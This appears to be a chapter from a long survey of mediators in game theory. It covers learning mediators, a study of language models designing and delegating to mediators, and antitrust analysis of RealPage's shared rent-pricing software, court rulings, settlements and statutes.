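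The correlated model did worst when play was highly predictable. In a game with three actions, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini played the only pure Nash equilibrium 98–99% of the time when paired with themselves or each other. The logit model can come close to this behaviour with a higher β, while the correlated model still spread probability over other outcomes.

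## Mediators for learning agents and language models

The mediators described so far follow rules worked out in advance for players who already understand the game. AI agents often have to learn a game by trial and error, and a mediator may have to learn alongside them. In 2003, Greenwald and Hall proposed correlated Q-learning. In each situation, agents estimate the long-run value of every combination of actions, then choose what to do using a correlated equilibrium of the game with those values as payoffs. Researchers have since trained and tested mediators with stronger powers, including some that act for the players who delegate to them and others that pay the players.

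### Improving on what players would have done

Punishing outsiders is especially harmful while agents are still learning, because an agent exploring its options will sometimes stay out by chance. In 2021, *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* proposed a less punitive rule. Each player submits an action and states whether she delegates. The mediator calculates what every player would get from the submitted actions, then looks for an outcome that is better for the delegators.

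Let s be the submitted combination of actions and D the set of players who delegate. The Pareto Mediator picks the combination s′ that maximises the delegators' total payoff, Σ uᵢ(s′) over all i in D, subject to two conditions:

- uᵢ(s′) ≥ uᵢ(s) for every delegator i, so none of them loses by the change.
- s′ⱼ = sⱼ for every player j who did not delegate.

If fewer than two players delegate, the mediator changes nothing. It must know the submitted actions and the delegators' payoffs, so it needs more information than a mediator that learns only who has delegated.

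In the prisoner's dilemma, both players can submit "defect" and delegate. The mediator then cooperates for both, which raises their payoffs from 1 to 2 each. The submitted action serves as a fallback, so submitting "cooperate" is a mistake. If Alice submits "cooperate" while Bob submits "defect", she gets 0 and he gets 3, and the mediator can't raise her payoff without lowering his.

With two players, delegating an action is never worse than playing it directly. If the other player doesn't delegate, the payoffs are the same either way. If both delegate, the mediator guarantees each player at least the payoff from the submitted actions. Any pure Nash equilibrium in which both delegate has a total payoff at least as high as every pure Nash equilibrium of the original game.

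The first guarantee fails with three players. If the villagers from the road example all submit "don't pay" and two of them delegate, the mediator pays for those two. The third villager then does better by not delegating.

The experiments compared this mediator with a punishing one, using simple learners that mostly repeat whatever has given them the best payoff so far. The punishing mediator maximises the total payoff if everybody delegates. Otherwise, it minimises the payoffs of players who don't delegate, however much this lowers the delegators' own payoffs. In games with random payoffs, the two mediators did about equally well with two players and two actions each. The punishing mediator did worse than the other as the games grew, and few agents delegated to it when there were many actions.

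Another test used restaurant ratings from Yelp. Agents reserved tables at 300 restaurants, and a mediator could change the reservations of those who delegated. When the ratings matched the agents' tastes, the Pareto Mediator did almost as well as a planner that assigned every table. When private tastes mattered more than the ratings, the planner often sent agents to restaurants they disliked. The Pareto Mediator did much better because agents could stop delegating if it misjudged their tastes.

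In Cleanup, a video game in which two agents must clean a river so that apples will grow, agents learned to delegate to the Pareto Mediator every time and never learned to delegate to the punishing one. But the Pareto Mediator in this test played a policy trained beforehand to maximise the agents' total reward, and did not check that both would gain. The punishing mediator was also a weak comparison in all the experiments, since a much milder threat is often enough to keep players delegating.

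### Training the mediator with the players

*Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) dealt with the free-riding problem by letting the mediator learn how firmly to respond to outsiders. In reinforcement learning, a program adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. Here, each agent learns separately from its own rewards and has one extra action, committing to the mediator. The mediator, also a learning program, chooses actions for the agents who have committed, and its choices can depend on which agents these are. Its reward is the sum of the committed agents' rewards.

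A mediator with no other goal can drive agents away, either by sacrificing one member for the others or by letting outsiders profit from the members' cooperation. The researchers therefore added two constraints. Let Vᵢ(C) be agent i's expected reward from now on if the group C has committed.

- **Incentive compatibility.** Averaged over the groups that i joins, Vᵢ(C) must be at least what i would get if it left and the others stayed.
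- **Encouragement.** Averaged over the groups that i does not join, Vᵢ(C) must be no more than what i would get by joining.

The constraints use averages because an agent decides whether to commit before it knows who else will. To check the constraints, the mediator trains a network to estimate the future rewards of all agents, inside and outside the group, and then compares the estimates for a group with and without agent i.

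The constraints enter training as adjustable weights. When the mediator chooses an action for agent i, it maximises

Σ rⱼ (over members) + λᵢ · rᵢ − Σ μⱼ · rⱼ (over outsiders),

where r stands for rewards. The weight λᵢ rises as long as agent i would do better outside, and μⱼ rises as long as outsider j would do worse by joining. Both weights fall when there is room to spare. The researchers deny that the last term punishes outsiders, since members merely cooperate less often while somebody is missing. For an outsider, the effect on the reward is the same.

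In a prisoner's dilemma, agents without a mediator almost never cooperated. With a mediator that ignored the constraints, both agents committed to it about 96% of the time, and when they did, it cooperated on their behalf 98% of the time. The encouragement constraint is never needed with two agents, because no agent is left outside when both have committed.

It matters in a public-goods game with three agents, where each can contribute one unit and the group shares double the total. If all contribute, each agent ends with one unit more than it started with. If the mediator contributes whenever at least two agents commit, the third gains 4/3 by staying out, more than the 1 it would gain by joining. If the mediator contributes with a probability of only 0.75 when exactly two commit, the third gains 2/3 × 2 × 0.75 = 1 by staying out, no more than by joining. The same softened threat would work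 for the villagers. Training produced a probability of 0.774, close to 0.75.

| Public-goods game | No mediator | Mediator without constraints | Mediator with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3 agents, one round** | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| **10 agents, one round** | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| **25 agents, one round** | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| **3 agents, ten rounds, committing for one round at a time** | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
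| **3 agents, ten rounds, committing for all ten** | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The numbers are average rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. The last two rows show the effect of the commitment window, the number of rounds for which an agent hands over control. When the window is longer than one round, joining only has to be worthwhile on average rather than in every round.

A two-round prisoner's dilemma isolates the effect of how long agents must commit to a mediator. Mutual cooperation gives the first agent a payoff of -1 in round one and 2 in round two, while mutual defection gives it 0 in both rounds. The first agent committed in round one only 1% of the time when agents could commit for one round at a time, but 99% of the time when it had to commit for both rounds or neither.

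A separate experiment tests the incentive-compatibility constraint in a prisoner's dilemma where the second agent can also sacrifice itself. The sacrifice gives the first agent 5 and the second 0, compared with 2 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. Without constraints, the mediator learned to sacrifice the second agent, who then almost never committed. With them, it chose mutual cooperation 60% of the time and the sacrifice 40% of the time. Both agents committed at least 98% of the time, and their total reward was about 4.35. The highest total the second agent would accept is 4.5.

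The researchers chose these games because each has an obvious best outcome, so incentives would be the only difficulty. They did not compare their method with others, and they left mediators that only recommend actions to future work.

### Paying learners to settle on an equilibrium

A mediator can also let players choose all their own moves but change their payoffs. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2026, revised from 2023 work) studies a mediator that watches players repeat a game for T rounds and may pay them after each round. The goal is to get them to settle on a chosen equilibrium while the average payment per round shrinks towards zero.

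The players only need to learn well enough that their average regret per round approaches zero over time. A player's regret is the difference between what she earned and what the best fixed strategy would have earned her over the same rounds, payments included. Many standard learning algorithms achieve this, with total regret that grows like √T over T rounds.

Suppose two hunters each choose between stag and hare. Hare is worth 1/2 whatever the other does, while stag is worth 1 if both choose it and 0 otherwise. Both choosing stag is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing hare, so learners who start out wary may settle on hare. The mediator offers a hunter who chooses stag a bonus of 0.1 if the other does too, and 1.1 if he doesn't. Stag is now worth 1.1 in either case, so both hunters learn to choose it. Once they do, the mediator pays each of them only the 0.1 bonus, because the larger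 one is due only when the other hunter chooses hare.

The general scheme for one-stage games works the same way. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the mediator pays a player who takes her target action a small bonus α, plus 1 if anybody else has departed from the target. The target action then beats every alternative by at least α. A player whose total regret over T rounds is √T can therefore depart from it in at most about √T/α rounds, a share of 1/(α√T). The mediator's average payment is about α for the bonus, plus an amount similar to that share for the extra payments of 1. Setting α to T^(−1/4) makes both the average payment and the share of rounds with departures shrink at the rate T^(−1/4). For a million rounds, this rate gives about 0.03, before constants that depend on the game.

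The mediator's total payments still grow without limit, and Zhang and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. In their example, players are at the worse of two equilibria, and the mediator has a total budget of B. To move them, it must offer more than 1/2 for some outcome. The players can choose that outcome and collect the money, but they can do this at most 2B times before the budget runs out. In all later rounds, they can return to the worse equilibrium, and their average regret still vanishes.

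In games with several stages, the result depends on whether the mediator observes players' full strategies, including what they would have done in situations that never arose, or only the moves they made.

| Game and feedback | Limit on payments | Can the mediator steer? | Rate at which average payments and departures shrink |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Any** | Fixed total | Not in general | |
| **One stage** | Fixed amount per round | Yes | T^(−1/4) |
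| **Several stages, full strategies seen** | Fixed amount per round | Yes | T^(−1/4) |
| **Several stages, only moves seen** | Fixed amount per round | Not in general | |
| **Several stages, only moves seen** | Amount per round may grow like T^(1/8) | Yes | T^(−1/8) |

A larger hunt, with n hunters, explains the second impossibility. Each hunter must choose stag or hare without knowing whether she is hunting alone or in a group. Usually, one randomly chosen hunter hunts alone and gets 1/2 for choosing hare and nothing for choosing stag. Occasionally, all n hunt in turn, starting with a random hunter. As soon as one chooses hare, the hunt ends and everyone gets nothing. If all choose stag, each gets 1.

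If everybody is choosing hare, the mediator has to make stag attractive to each hunter. It could pay lone hunters for choosing stag, but it would have to keep paying them in almost every round after they had all switched. It could instead pay a hunter who goes first in a group hunt and chooses stag when the next hunter chooses hare. Those payments would stop in the good equilibrium. But a given hunter goes first in a group only 1/n times as often as she hunts alone, so the bonus must exceed n/2 to make up for the hares she gives up. If the group is large enough, that is more than any fixed limit on payments allows.

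The mediator also has to give advice if the target involves randomising. Zhang and colleagues describe a game whose best Nash equilibrium is mixed, and no mediator can steer players to that equilibrium through payments alone. A mediator that also gives advice can steer players to any Bayes correlated equilibrium, a class that includes the communication equilibria, under the same conditions and at the same rates. The proof treats the advice as something players observe in a larger game, in which "always obey" is a pure equilibrium. In Chicken, the mediator could draw its usual recommendations and insure each driver against the other's disobedience. Cason and Sharma attributed disobedience in their experiment to doubt about the other player, though the theorem is about learning algorithms, not people.

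If the mediator sees full strategies, it can also search for the best equilibrium while it steers, but payments and departures then shrink more slowly, at the rate T^(−1/6). It is an open problem whether the mediator can do this in games with several stages when it sees only the moves. Slow rates matter in practice, because T^(−1/8) is still about 0.18 after a million rounds and takes a trillion rounds to fall to 0.03.

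### Language models that propose their own mediator

Language models can play a game from its written rules without being trained on it, so researchers can give them a mediator and observe how they play. *CoopEval* (2026) did this with six players built from five models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The prompts told each model to maximise its own points and used neutral labels for the actions to keep the models from recognising a game by name.

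The models played four games in which cooperation is better for everyone but selfish reasoning leads away from it:

- **Prisoner's dilemma.** The payoffs are the same as in the earlier example of delegation.
- **Traveller's dilemma.** Two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller gets her price plus 2 and the other gets that same price minus 2.
- **Trust game.** One player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides at the same moment whether to share the returns.
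- **Public-goods game.** Three players decide whether to contribute to a pot, which grows by half before they share it equally.

Each model proposed a rule for which action the mediator would play for its delegators, depending on how many there were. The models then voted for all the rules they approved of, and the rule with the most votes won. Each model then chose whether to delegate or act for itself. In the contract version, the models proposed and voted on payments between players for particular actions, and the winning contract took effect only if every player signed it. In other versions, the models played the game repeatedly with the same partner, or changed partners and were shown each player's record.

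The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 means everybody defects and 1 means everybody cooperates. The scores for single games are converted from the reported payoffs.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Public goods | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Repetition** | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
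| **Reputation, partner's record** | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.32 | |
| **Reputation, with past partners' records** | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.23 | |
| **Mediation** | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contracts** | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Mediation raised the average from 0.07 to 0.70, and contracts raised it to 0.80. Almost all of the difference between the two came from the public-goods game. In the other three games, mediation averaged 0.77 and contracts averaged 0.78.

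Mediation is harder with three players because all of them usually have to delegate before the mediator cooperates, and the weaker models often didn't delegate. GPT-4o scored only 0.24 on average with mediation and Qwen3-30B 0.58, while the other four players scored between 0.76 and 0.87. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as its best action but still chose at random in order to stay unpredictable. If we draw players at random from the six, a group of three avoids both weak models only 30% of the time, compared with 44% for a pair.

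The proposed mediators were also worse in some games than in others. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, it was a Nash equilibrium for everyone to delegate under 80–89% of the proposals. The rate was roughly 22 percentage points lower in the other two games. Voting could make up for some bad proposals, since one good proposal was often enough.

A judge model, GPT-5.2, sorted the reasons the models gave for their choices. With mediation, the models mostly cited their own payoff and the game's equilibrium, and rarely mentioned whether they could trust the other players. That makes sense in the prisoner's dilemma, where delegating to a well-designed mediator is never worse than defecting. No mediator of this kind can guarantee this in the traveller's dilemma or the trust game, so a player there should delegate only if she expects the others to do the same.

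The last column of the table comes from a simulation of users switching to whichever models earn more. It starts with equal shares of all six players and increases the shares of the successful ones over 1,000 steps. Without a mechanism, this removes the few cooperators and lowers the average to 0.02. With mediation, it removes the models that delegate unreliably and raises the average to a perfect 1.00. No model learns during the simulation, so the average rises only because the mix of players changes.

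The experiment involved more than 50,000 decisions but only three repetitions of each match-up, so the averages are more reliable than the result for any single pairing. The games are tiny, with two or three players and at most four actions each. The software carried out the winning rule exactly, so the experiment didn't test how the models would act if the mediator might break its rule. The models' developers have since released stronger ones, which may design better mediators or find ways to exploit them.

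*CoopEval* left out mediators that only advise, since they can't help in these dilemmas. But it included a stag hunt as a check, and an adviser could in principle be enough in that game because hunting stag together is already an equilibrium. The models averaged 3.67 out of a possible 5 there on their own, and 4.71 when they could delegate.

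## Shared pricing software as a mediator among competitors

A mediator among competing firms can make every firm better off while harming people outside the game. In the traveller's dilemma that *CoopEval* gave to language models, two sellers "cooperate" by both naming the highest price. The game leaves out their customers, so a mediator that raises prices gets a better score. The mediation value has the same limitation because it counts only the players' payoffs.

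Critics accuse RealPage, a Texas software company, of acting as a mediator among American landlords. Its programs recommend rents for apartments, and many competing landlords use them.

### Reports, advice and obedience

According to Crowell's *DOJ Signals Increased Antitrust Scrutiny of Algorithmic Pricing in Willow Bridge Decision*, the US government alleged in its complaint that RealPage collected competing landlords' records of actual rents, discounts, vacancies and lease end dates, and used them to recommend rents. In the terms of the theory, landlords report their private information and the software replies with a recommended action. Property-management programs allegedly supplied the data directly, which leaves landlords less room to lie than if a mediator had to ask them for it.

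Obedience is easier to measure here than in most markets. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, cite a report that managers accept 80–90% of recommended rents. But we can't tell from this rate why they accept. A landlord might accept a rent because she would have chosen it herself with the same information. If the recommended rent is higher than that, she could earn more by undercutting the others, so she would need some other reason to obey, such as fear that rivals will retaliate.

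### Hubs, spokes and a rim

US antitrust law depends heavily on whether competitors have agreed with each other. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but competitors may charge similar prices if each decides alone.

*Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), a ruling on hotel software by the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, explains how a shared supplier can connect competitors. In a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, the supplier is the hub, the competitors are the spokes, and an agreement among the competitors is the rim. If ten landlords each buy the same program for their own reasons, there is no rim. An understanding among them that the others will follow the program's prices too would create one, even if the landlords never meet.

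Courts treat a price-fixing agreement among competitors as illegal in itself. For most other agreements, including an ordinary software licence, they weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. Direct evidence that competitors agreed with each other is rare, so plaintiffs usually rely on parallel behaviour together with "plus factors", such as a motive to conspire or conduct that would be against a firm's interests if it were acting alone.

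### What a developer can do without a cartel

Shared pricing software can harm customers even when the competing firms have no agreement with one another. Harrington (2022) studies a developer that designs a pricing algorithm to maximise its own profit, while each firm decides separately whether to buy it, in *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition*. Outsourcing doesn't reduce competition in his model, but it makes prices more sensitive to changes in demand. This raises industry profit and lowers consumer welfare, especially when products are close substitutes.

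For example, suppose two landlords each let a − p + r/2 apartments, where p is the landlord's own rent, r is the other landlord's rent, and a is 90 in a slack season and 150 in a busy one. The seasons are equally likely, and costs are zero. Only the software can detect the season, so a landlord without it charges the same rent all year. The last column assumes the other landlord has the software.

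| Pricing rule | Rent in slack and busy seasons | Average rent | Average profit with the software | Average profit without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Best for each landlord separately** | 60, 100 | 80 | 6,800 | 6,400 |
| **Best for the developer** | 50, 110 | 80 | 6,850 | 6,400 |
| **Best for both landlords together** | 90, 150 | 120 | 7,650 | 8,100 |

The developer can charge each landlord up to the difference between the last two columns, which is 400 under the first rule and 450 under the second. No other rule allows a higher fee. Raising the average rent above 80 would not help the developer, because a landlord without the software gains more from her rival's higher rents than a landlord who has it. Bigger seasonal swings do help, because only a landlord with the software can follow them. By the standard measure of consumer surplus, the swings cost tenants an average of 175 per landlord,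 while each landlord's profit before the fee rises by 50.

A cartel would prefer the third rule, but a landlord deciding alone would not pay for it, because she can earn 8,100 by charging 90 all year if her rival follows it. Landlords would need an agreement or a punishment to sustain the rule. Average rents would also differ under the cartel's rule, at 120 for a landlord with the software and 90 for one without it, whereas both charge 80 on average under the developer's rule. Harrington (2024), in *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement*, develops an empirical test for distinguishing an agreement to adopt an algorithm from separate decisions to adopt one.

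### Keeping cartel members in the dark

A mediator can help firms collude by giving each one less information. *Mediated Collusion* (Ortner, Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2024) studies intermediaries that recommend bids and can penalise firms for disobeying, for example by ending the collusion in future auctions.

Suppose two contractors in a cartel bid for a job. The work costs them nothing, the buyer will pay at most 100, and disobeying the cartel carries a penalty worth 60. If the designated loser knows the winning bid, she can bid slightly less and take the job, so the cartel can't sustain a winning bid above 60.

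The intermediary can instead tell the winner to bid 100 with probability 0.6 and 60 otherwise, while telling the loser only to bid more than 100. If the loser bids just under 100, she wins 60% of the time and expects to gain almost 60, which is no more than the penalty. If she bids just under 60, she always wins but still gains less than 60. A winner told to bid 60 could gain 40 by bidding 100, but this is also less than the penalty. The average price rises from 60 to 84. At least one real bidding ring did not tell its designated losers the winning bid, which it sometimes set much lower than theirs.

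The scheme works only if the intermediary can see every bid. If the buyer publishes only the winner's name and bid, a bidder who was supposed to lose can bid 99 and escape punishment if she doesn't win. She pays the penalty of 60 only when she has won 99. Ortner and colleagues prove that mediation gives the cartel no advantage in this case. Publishing all the bids makes it easier for the cartel to police them.

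Information about demand can also be dangerous for a cartel. Suppose two hotels evenly split a market whose guests will pay up to $100 a night. Ordinary nights, with 40 guests, and busy nights, with 60, are equally likely, and either hotel has room for everyone. A hotel that charges slightly less can take the other's half of the guests, but it loses future profits worth $2,500 when the other retaliates.

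A hotel that undercuts a price of $100 gains about $2,000 on an ordinary night and $3,000 on a busy one. If the hotels know that a night is busy, they can't keep the price above about $83. If they can't tell which kind of night it is, each expects to gain $2,500 by undercutting, which isn't enough to make it worthwhile, so they can charge $100 every night. An intermediary that knows the demand can therefore help the hotels keep prices high by not telling them what it is.

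The intermediary should generally reveal some information, because firms need it to choose profitable prices. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) show in *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* that the best policy for the cartel is "upper censorship", which reveals the state of the market up to some threshold and hides which of the higher states has occurred. Firms then charge the same price in all the hidden states, and in some of them that price is higher than a monopolist would charge. Like the mediator in Chicken, the intermediary makes obedience worthwhile by withholding some information from each player.

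These models show what an intermediary could do, but they don't establish what RealPage did. Such a mediator would also be hard to recognise from outside, because rigid prices and firms that know little about each other don't look like a conventional cartel.

### What happened to rents

Calder-Wang and Kim collected evidence on which management companies used pricing software and matched it with annual rents and occupancy in the 50 largest US metropolitan markets from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, their data covered 37,216 buildings with 7.2 million apartments. About a quarter of the buildings used pricing software, mostly RealPage's YieldStar or a rival product, LRO, which RealPage bought in December 2017.

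Shared pricing software may affect rents in either of two ways. Under "responsive pricing", it helps each landlord react faster to changes in demand. Under "algorithmic coordination", it recommends the rents that maximise users' joint profit. In a boom, both explanations predict higher rents and more empty apartments among users. In a recession, only responsive pricing predicts that users will charge less than other landlords and fill more apartments.

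Users did this in 2008–2010 and did the opposite in the recovery of 2014–2016, so the software did track demand better. But this tracking can still harm tenants. The developer in the example also adjusts rents more than competing landlords would choose to, lowering them in slack seasons and raising them in busy ones.

The evidence for coordination is that in places where many landlords used one of the two programs, its users charged higher rents and had lower occupancy. The spread of the other program had no statistically significant effect. Responsive pricing alone can't explain this pattern, since it predicts that rents and occupancy rise or fall together as adoption spreads. Unobserved differences in costs could still explain it.

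Calder-Wang and Kim therefore estimated how renters in ten cities choose among buildings. They then tested whether landlords who used the same program behaved more as if they were maximising their joint profit or their separate profits. Before the 2017 acquisition, the joint-profit model fitted better, but there was no significant evidence of coordination between users of the two different programs. After the acquisition, the test for full coordination across both groups was still not significant, possibly because RealPage had not yet combined the two systems.

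The estimated difference between joint and separate pricing was $25 per apartment per month in 2019. Calder-Wang and Kim apply this to 4.2 million apartments and report a total of about $1.5 billion a year, although multiplying the two rounded figures gives $1.26 billion. Their test shows which of two simplified models is closer to the data. They did not see the algorithms, and they say that the test detects neither an act of coordination nor a breach of the law.

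The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) estimated the cost at $70 a month for each affected apartment, or $3.8 billion in total in 2023. Its *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) uses two estimates from an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's study. If one building raises its rent by 1%, it loses about 4.79% of its demand, because tenants can rent in another building. If all buildings raise their rents by 1% together, demand falls by only about 1.93%.

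The Council interpolated between these figures based on the share of apartments using RealPage's software. If a quarter of apartments use it, the estimated loss of demand is about 4.08%. The textbook formula for the most profitable price then gives a rent about 5% higher than a landlord setting prices alone would charge.

This calculation assumes coordination and estimates its cost, so it is not separate evidence that coordination happened. It also leaves out any benefit from responsive pricing. Axios' *Pricing software adds billions to rental costs, White House says* (2024) reports RealPage's complaint that the Council had never contacted it.

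Even the lower estimate may be hard to interpret. PYMNTS reports an argument by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol that a nearly full building can't take many tenants from a rival that raises its rent. Each landlord then risks losing fewer tenants by raising rents alone, so coordination adds less. The $25 figure could therefore be small even if landlords did coordinate.

Another possibility is that shared data changed rents while each landlord pursued her own profit. In the preliminary draft *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) try to separate this "information effect" from collusion using Bayes correlated equilibrium. This concept covers every outcome possible when landlords have extra signals and each pursues her own profit, so in principle rents outside that range would need another explanation.

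### Two appeals courts, one software company

American courts have reached different results in two cases about hotel software from Cendyn. In the Ninth Circuit's *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), guests sued Las Vegas hotels. On appeal, they dropped their claim of a hub-and-spoke agreement, as Baker McKenzie's *United States Ninth Circuit on algorithmic pricing* (2025) explains, and relied on the hotels' separate licences with Cendyn. The court upheld the dismissal because neither the terms nor the operation of these licences restrained competition. In December 2025, it refused to rehear the case before a larger panel.

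Guests of casino-hotels in Atlantic City alleged a rim, meaning an agreement among the competing hotels themselves. They claimed that the hotels sent Cendyn current, nonpublic data on prices and occupancy, that its software processed each hotel's data along with its competitors', and that the hotels charged the recommended rate 90% of the time. They also claimed that the hotels had previously kept rooms cheap to attract gamblers. In July 2026, the Third Circuit revived the case. It held that these allegations could support a finding of conspiracy if true, but it has not decided whether they are true.

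The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) sees an emerging consensus in such rulings. A claim that users agreed with one another may survive an early request to dismiss it if the plaintiffs allege that competitors pooled sensitive, nonpublic data to produce the recommendations, but probably won't otherwise. In effect, courts are considering the information the mediator receives as well as the recommendations it makes.

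### What the RealPage settlement takes away

The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and later added six property managers as defendants. It alleged that landlords agreed with RealPage to align their pricing by adopting the software and sharing data, and that they understood the likely effect. RealPage settled in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing.

The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) mainly restricts the reports that landlords make to the mediator:

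- **Current advice.** The software may not use other owners' nonpublic data when it recommends a rent, apart from a narrow exception for properties with little history of their own. These may borrow data from a different metropolitan area.
- **Training.** RealPage may train its models on other owners' nonpublic data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. The models may not distinguish places more finely than by state.
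- **Rent data.** Older data on other owners' rents may train only a model that predicts whether tenants will renew their leases after receiving an offer.

Other terms make disobedience easier. RealPage must not reward landlords for accepting recommendations or obstruct them when they override one. If the software accepts rents automatically, each user must set the limits for doing so. A limit on daily price changes must apply equally to increases and decreases. RealPage also must not host discussions among landlords about pricing strategies or nonpublic market trends.

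In July 2026, the department filed a settlement with Willow Bridge, one of the property managers. This *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) also targets the rim by barring Willow Bridge from agreeing with a competitor, "expressly or tacitly", to use a particular pricing product. Willow Bridge may still use RealPage products that meet the terms of RealPage's own settlement, which the document treats as still awaiting court approval.

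Private and state cases have continued separately. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a federal judge approved settlements of nearly $360 million for renters in October 2026. Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell* reports that the deals cover 41 property companies, which deny wrongdoing, and that the case against RealPage continues, despite the first article's headline. Several states also maintain that the federal settlement leaves their own claims against RealPage intact.

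### Statutes and the European approach

California and New York passed laws on shared pricing algorithms in 2025. California's AB 325, which applies to every industry, prohibits using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an agreement to restrain trade. The law defines this as an algorithm that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data. It also prohibits coercing anyone to adopt the algorithm's recommended price, and makes it easier for plaintiffs to get past the first stage of a lawsuit.

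New York's law covers only residential rents but goes further within that market. It bars landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the advice of software that collects data from several owners, analyses them and recommends rents or other terms. Neither state limits its law to nonpublic data. Crowell notes that New Jersey followed in 2026 with its own law on algorithmic rent-setting.

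Competition authorities in France, Germany and Britain have warned about hub-and-spoke collusion through a common algorithm provider, according to *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025). The EU's Court of Justice considered a simpler case in *Eturas* (2016), in which the operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system acted as the mediator by sending agencies a message that announced a cap on online discounts. The court held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have colluded unless they publicly distanced themselves from it, reported it to the authorities or offered other evidence to rebut the presumption, such as regularly giving discounts above the cap.

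| Rule | What it removes from the mediator | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **RealPage settlement** | Competitors' current private reports, and pressure to obey | Public data, older private data and a common designer |
| **Willow Bridge settlement** | Agreements between competitors to use the same mediator | Separate decisions to use compliant software |
| **California's AB 325** | Use as part of an agreement, and coercion to obey | Voluntary use without an agreement |
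| **New York's law** | Rent advice based on several owners' data | Advice based on a landlord's own data |
| ***Eturas*** | Silence as a defence for agencies that knew of the cap | Agencies that reject or ignore the advice |

In *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026), the American Antitrust Institute asks how the federal settlement would stop RealPage from setting common pricing rules. It also questions an exception for data that a landlord enters about other owners' properties. RealPage may not train its models on these data or share them with other users, but its software may use them to advise the landlord who entered them.

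The first question matters even if RealPage follows every restriction on data, because the developer in the example with two landlords used no private data from competitors. It only had to know the season and sell both landlords the same rule.

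## What an AI system would need to be a trusted mediator

The theorems on mediation assume that the mediator follows its rule, has no stake in the outcome and keeps information confidential. An AI mediator would have to meet the same conditions. We can see what this involves by starting with the best draw in Chicken, which gives (C, C), (C, D) and (D, C) equal chances, and removing one assumption at a time.

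| Requirement | What can go wrong in Chicken without it |
|---|---|
| **A known rule that the mediator cannot change** | The mediator secretly draws (C, C) half the time |
| **No stake in the outcome** | A mediator that has bet on Alice draws (D, C) every time |
| **Private reports and advice** | Alice learns Bob's advice and dares when both should chicken out |
| **Correct payoffs** | Daring alone really pays 5.1, so a driver who hears C prefers to dare |
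| **No other channel between the players** | The drivers compare their advice and can expect at most 6 between them |
| **Acceptable effects on outsiders** | The payoffs leave out everyone else on the road |

Advice that harms outsiders can still be an equilibrium, so the theorems don't supply the last requirement.

Suppose Alice can read Bob's advice without his knowing. When both hear C, she dares and gets 5 instead of 4. Alice now dares while Bob plays C two times in three, and the roles are reversed the rest of the time. Her expected payoff rises from 10/3 to 11/3, while Bob's falls to 7/3, which is less than the 2.5 he would get in the mixed equilibrium. Bob still has no reason to disobey, because Alice always dares when he hears C.

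Suppose the advice stays private, but the mediator secretly draws (C, C) half the time and each lopsided pair a quarter of the time. The rounds in which a driver hears C then contribute 4 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/4 = 2.25 to that driver's expected payoff from obeying and 5 × 1/2 = 2.5 from daring, so a driver who knew the real odds would dare. Drivers who believe the published odds obey, and each averages 3.5 instead of 3.33, so the mediator may even mean well. But over 300 rounds, a driver will hear C about 225 times instead of the expected 200, which is three standard deviations too many. Once the drivers work out why, they will stop following the advice.

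### A mediator with something to gain

A single round gives the drivers no such evidence. Whatever odds the mediator uses, a driver who hears C could have heard it from an honest mediator. Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, call this an innocent explanation. They study an auctioneer who talks to each bidder privately and can break the rules as long as everything each bidder sees has an innocent explanation. An auction is credible if the auctioneer does not prefer any such deviation to following the rules. In one of their examples, a middleman on a 10% commission quotes the buyer a higher price than the seller asked for and keeps the difference.

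By this standard, a mediator that advises on one round of Chicken is credible only if it doesn't care which of the three pairs it draws. If it prefers one, it can recommend that pair every time. The drivers therefore need either a mediator with no preference among the pairs or an outside check on the draw.

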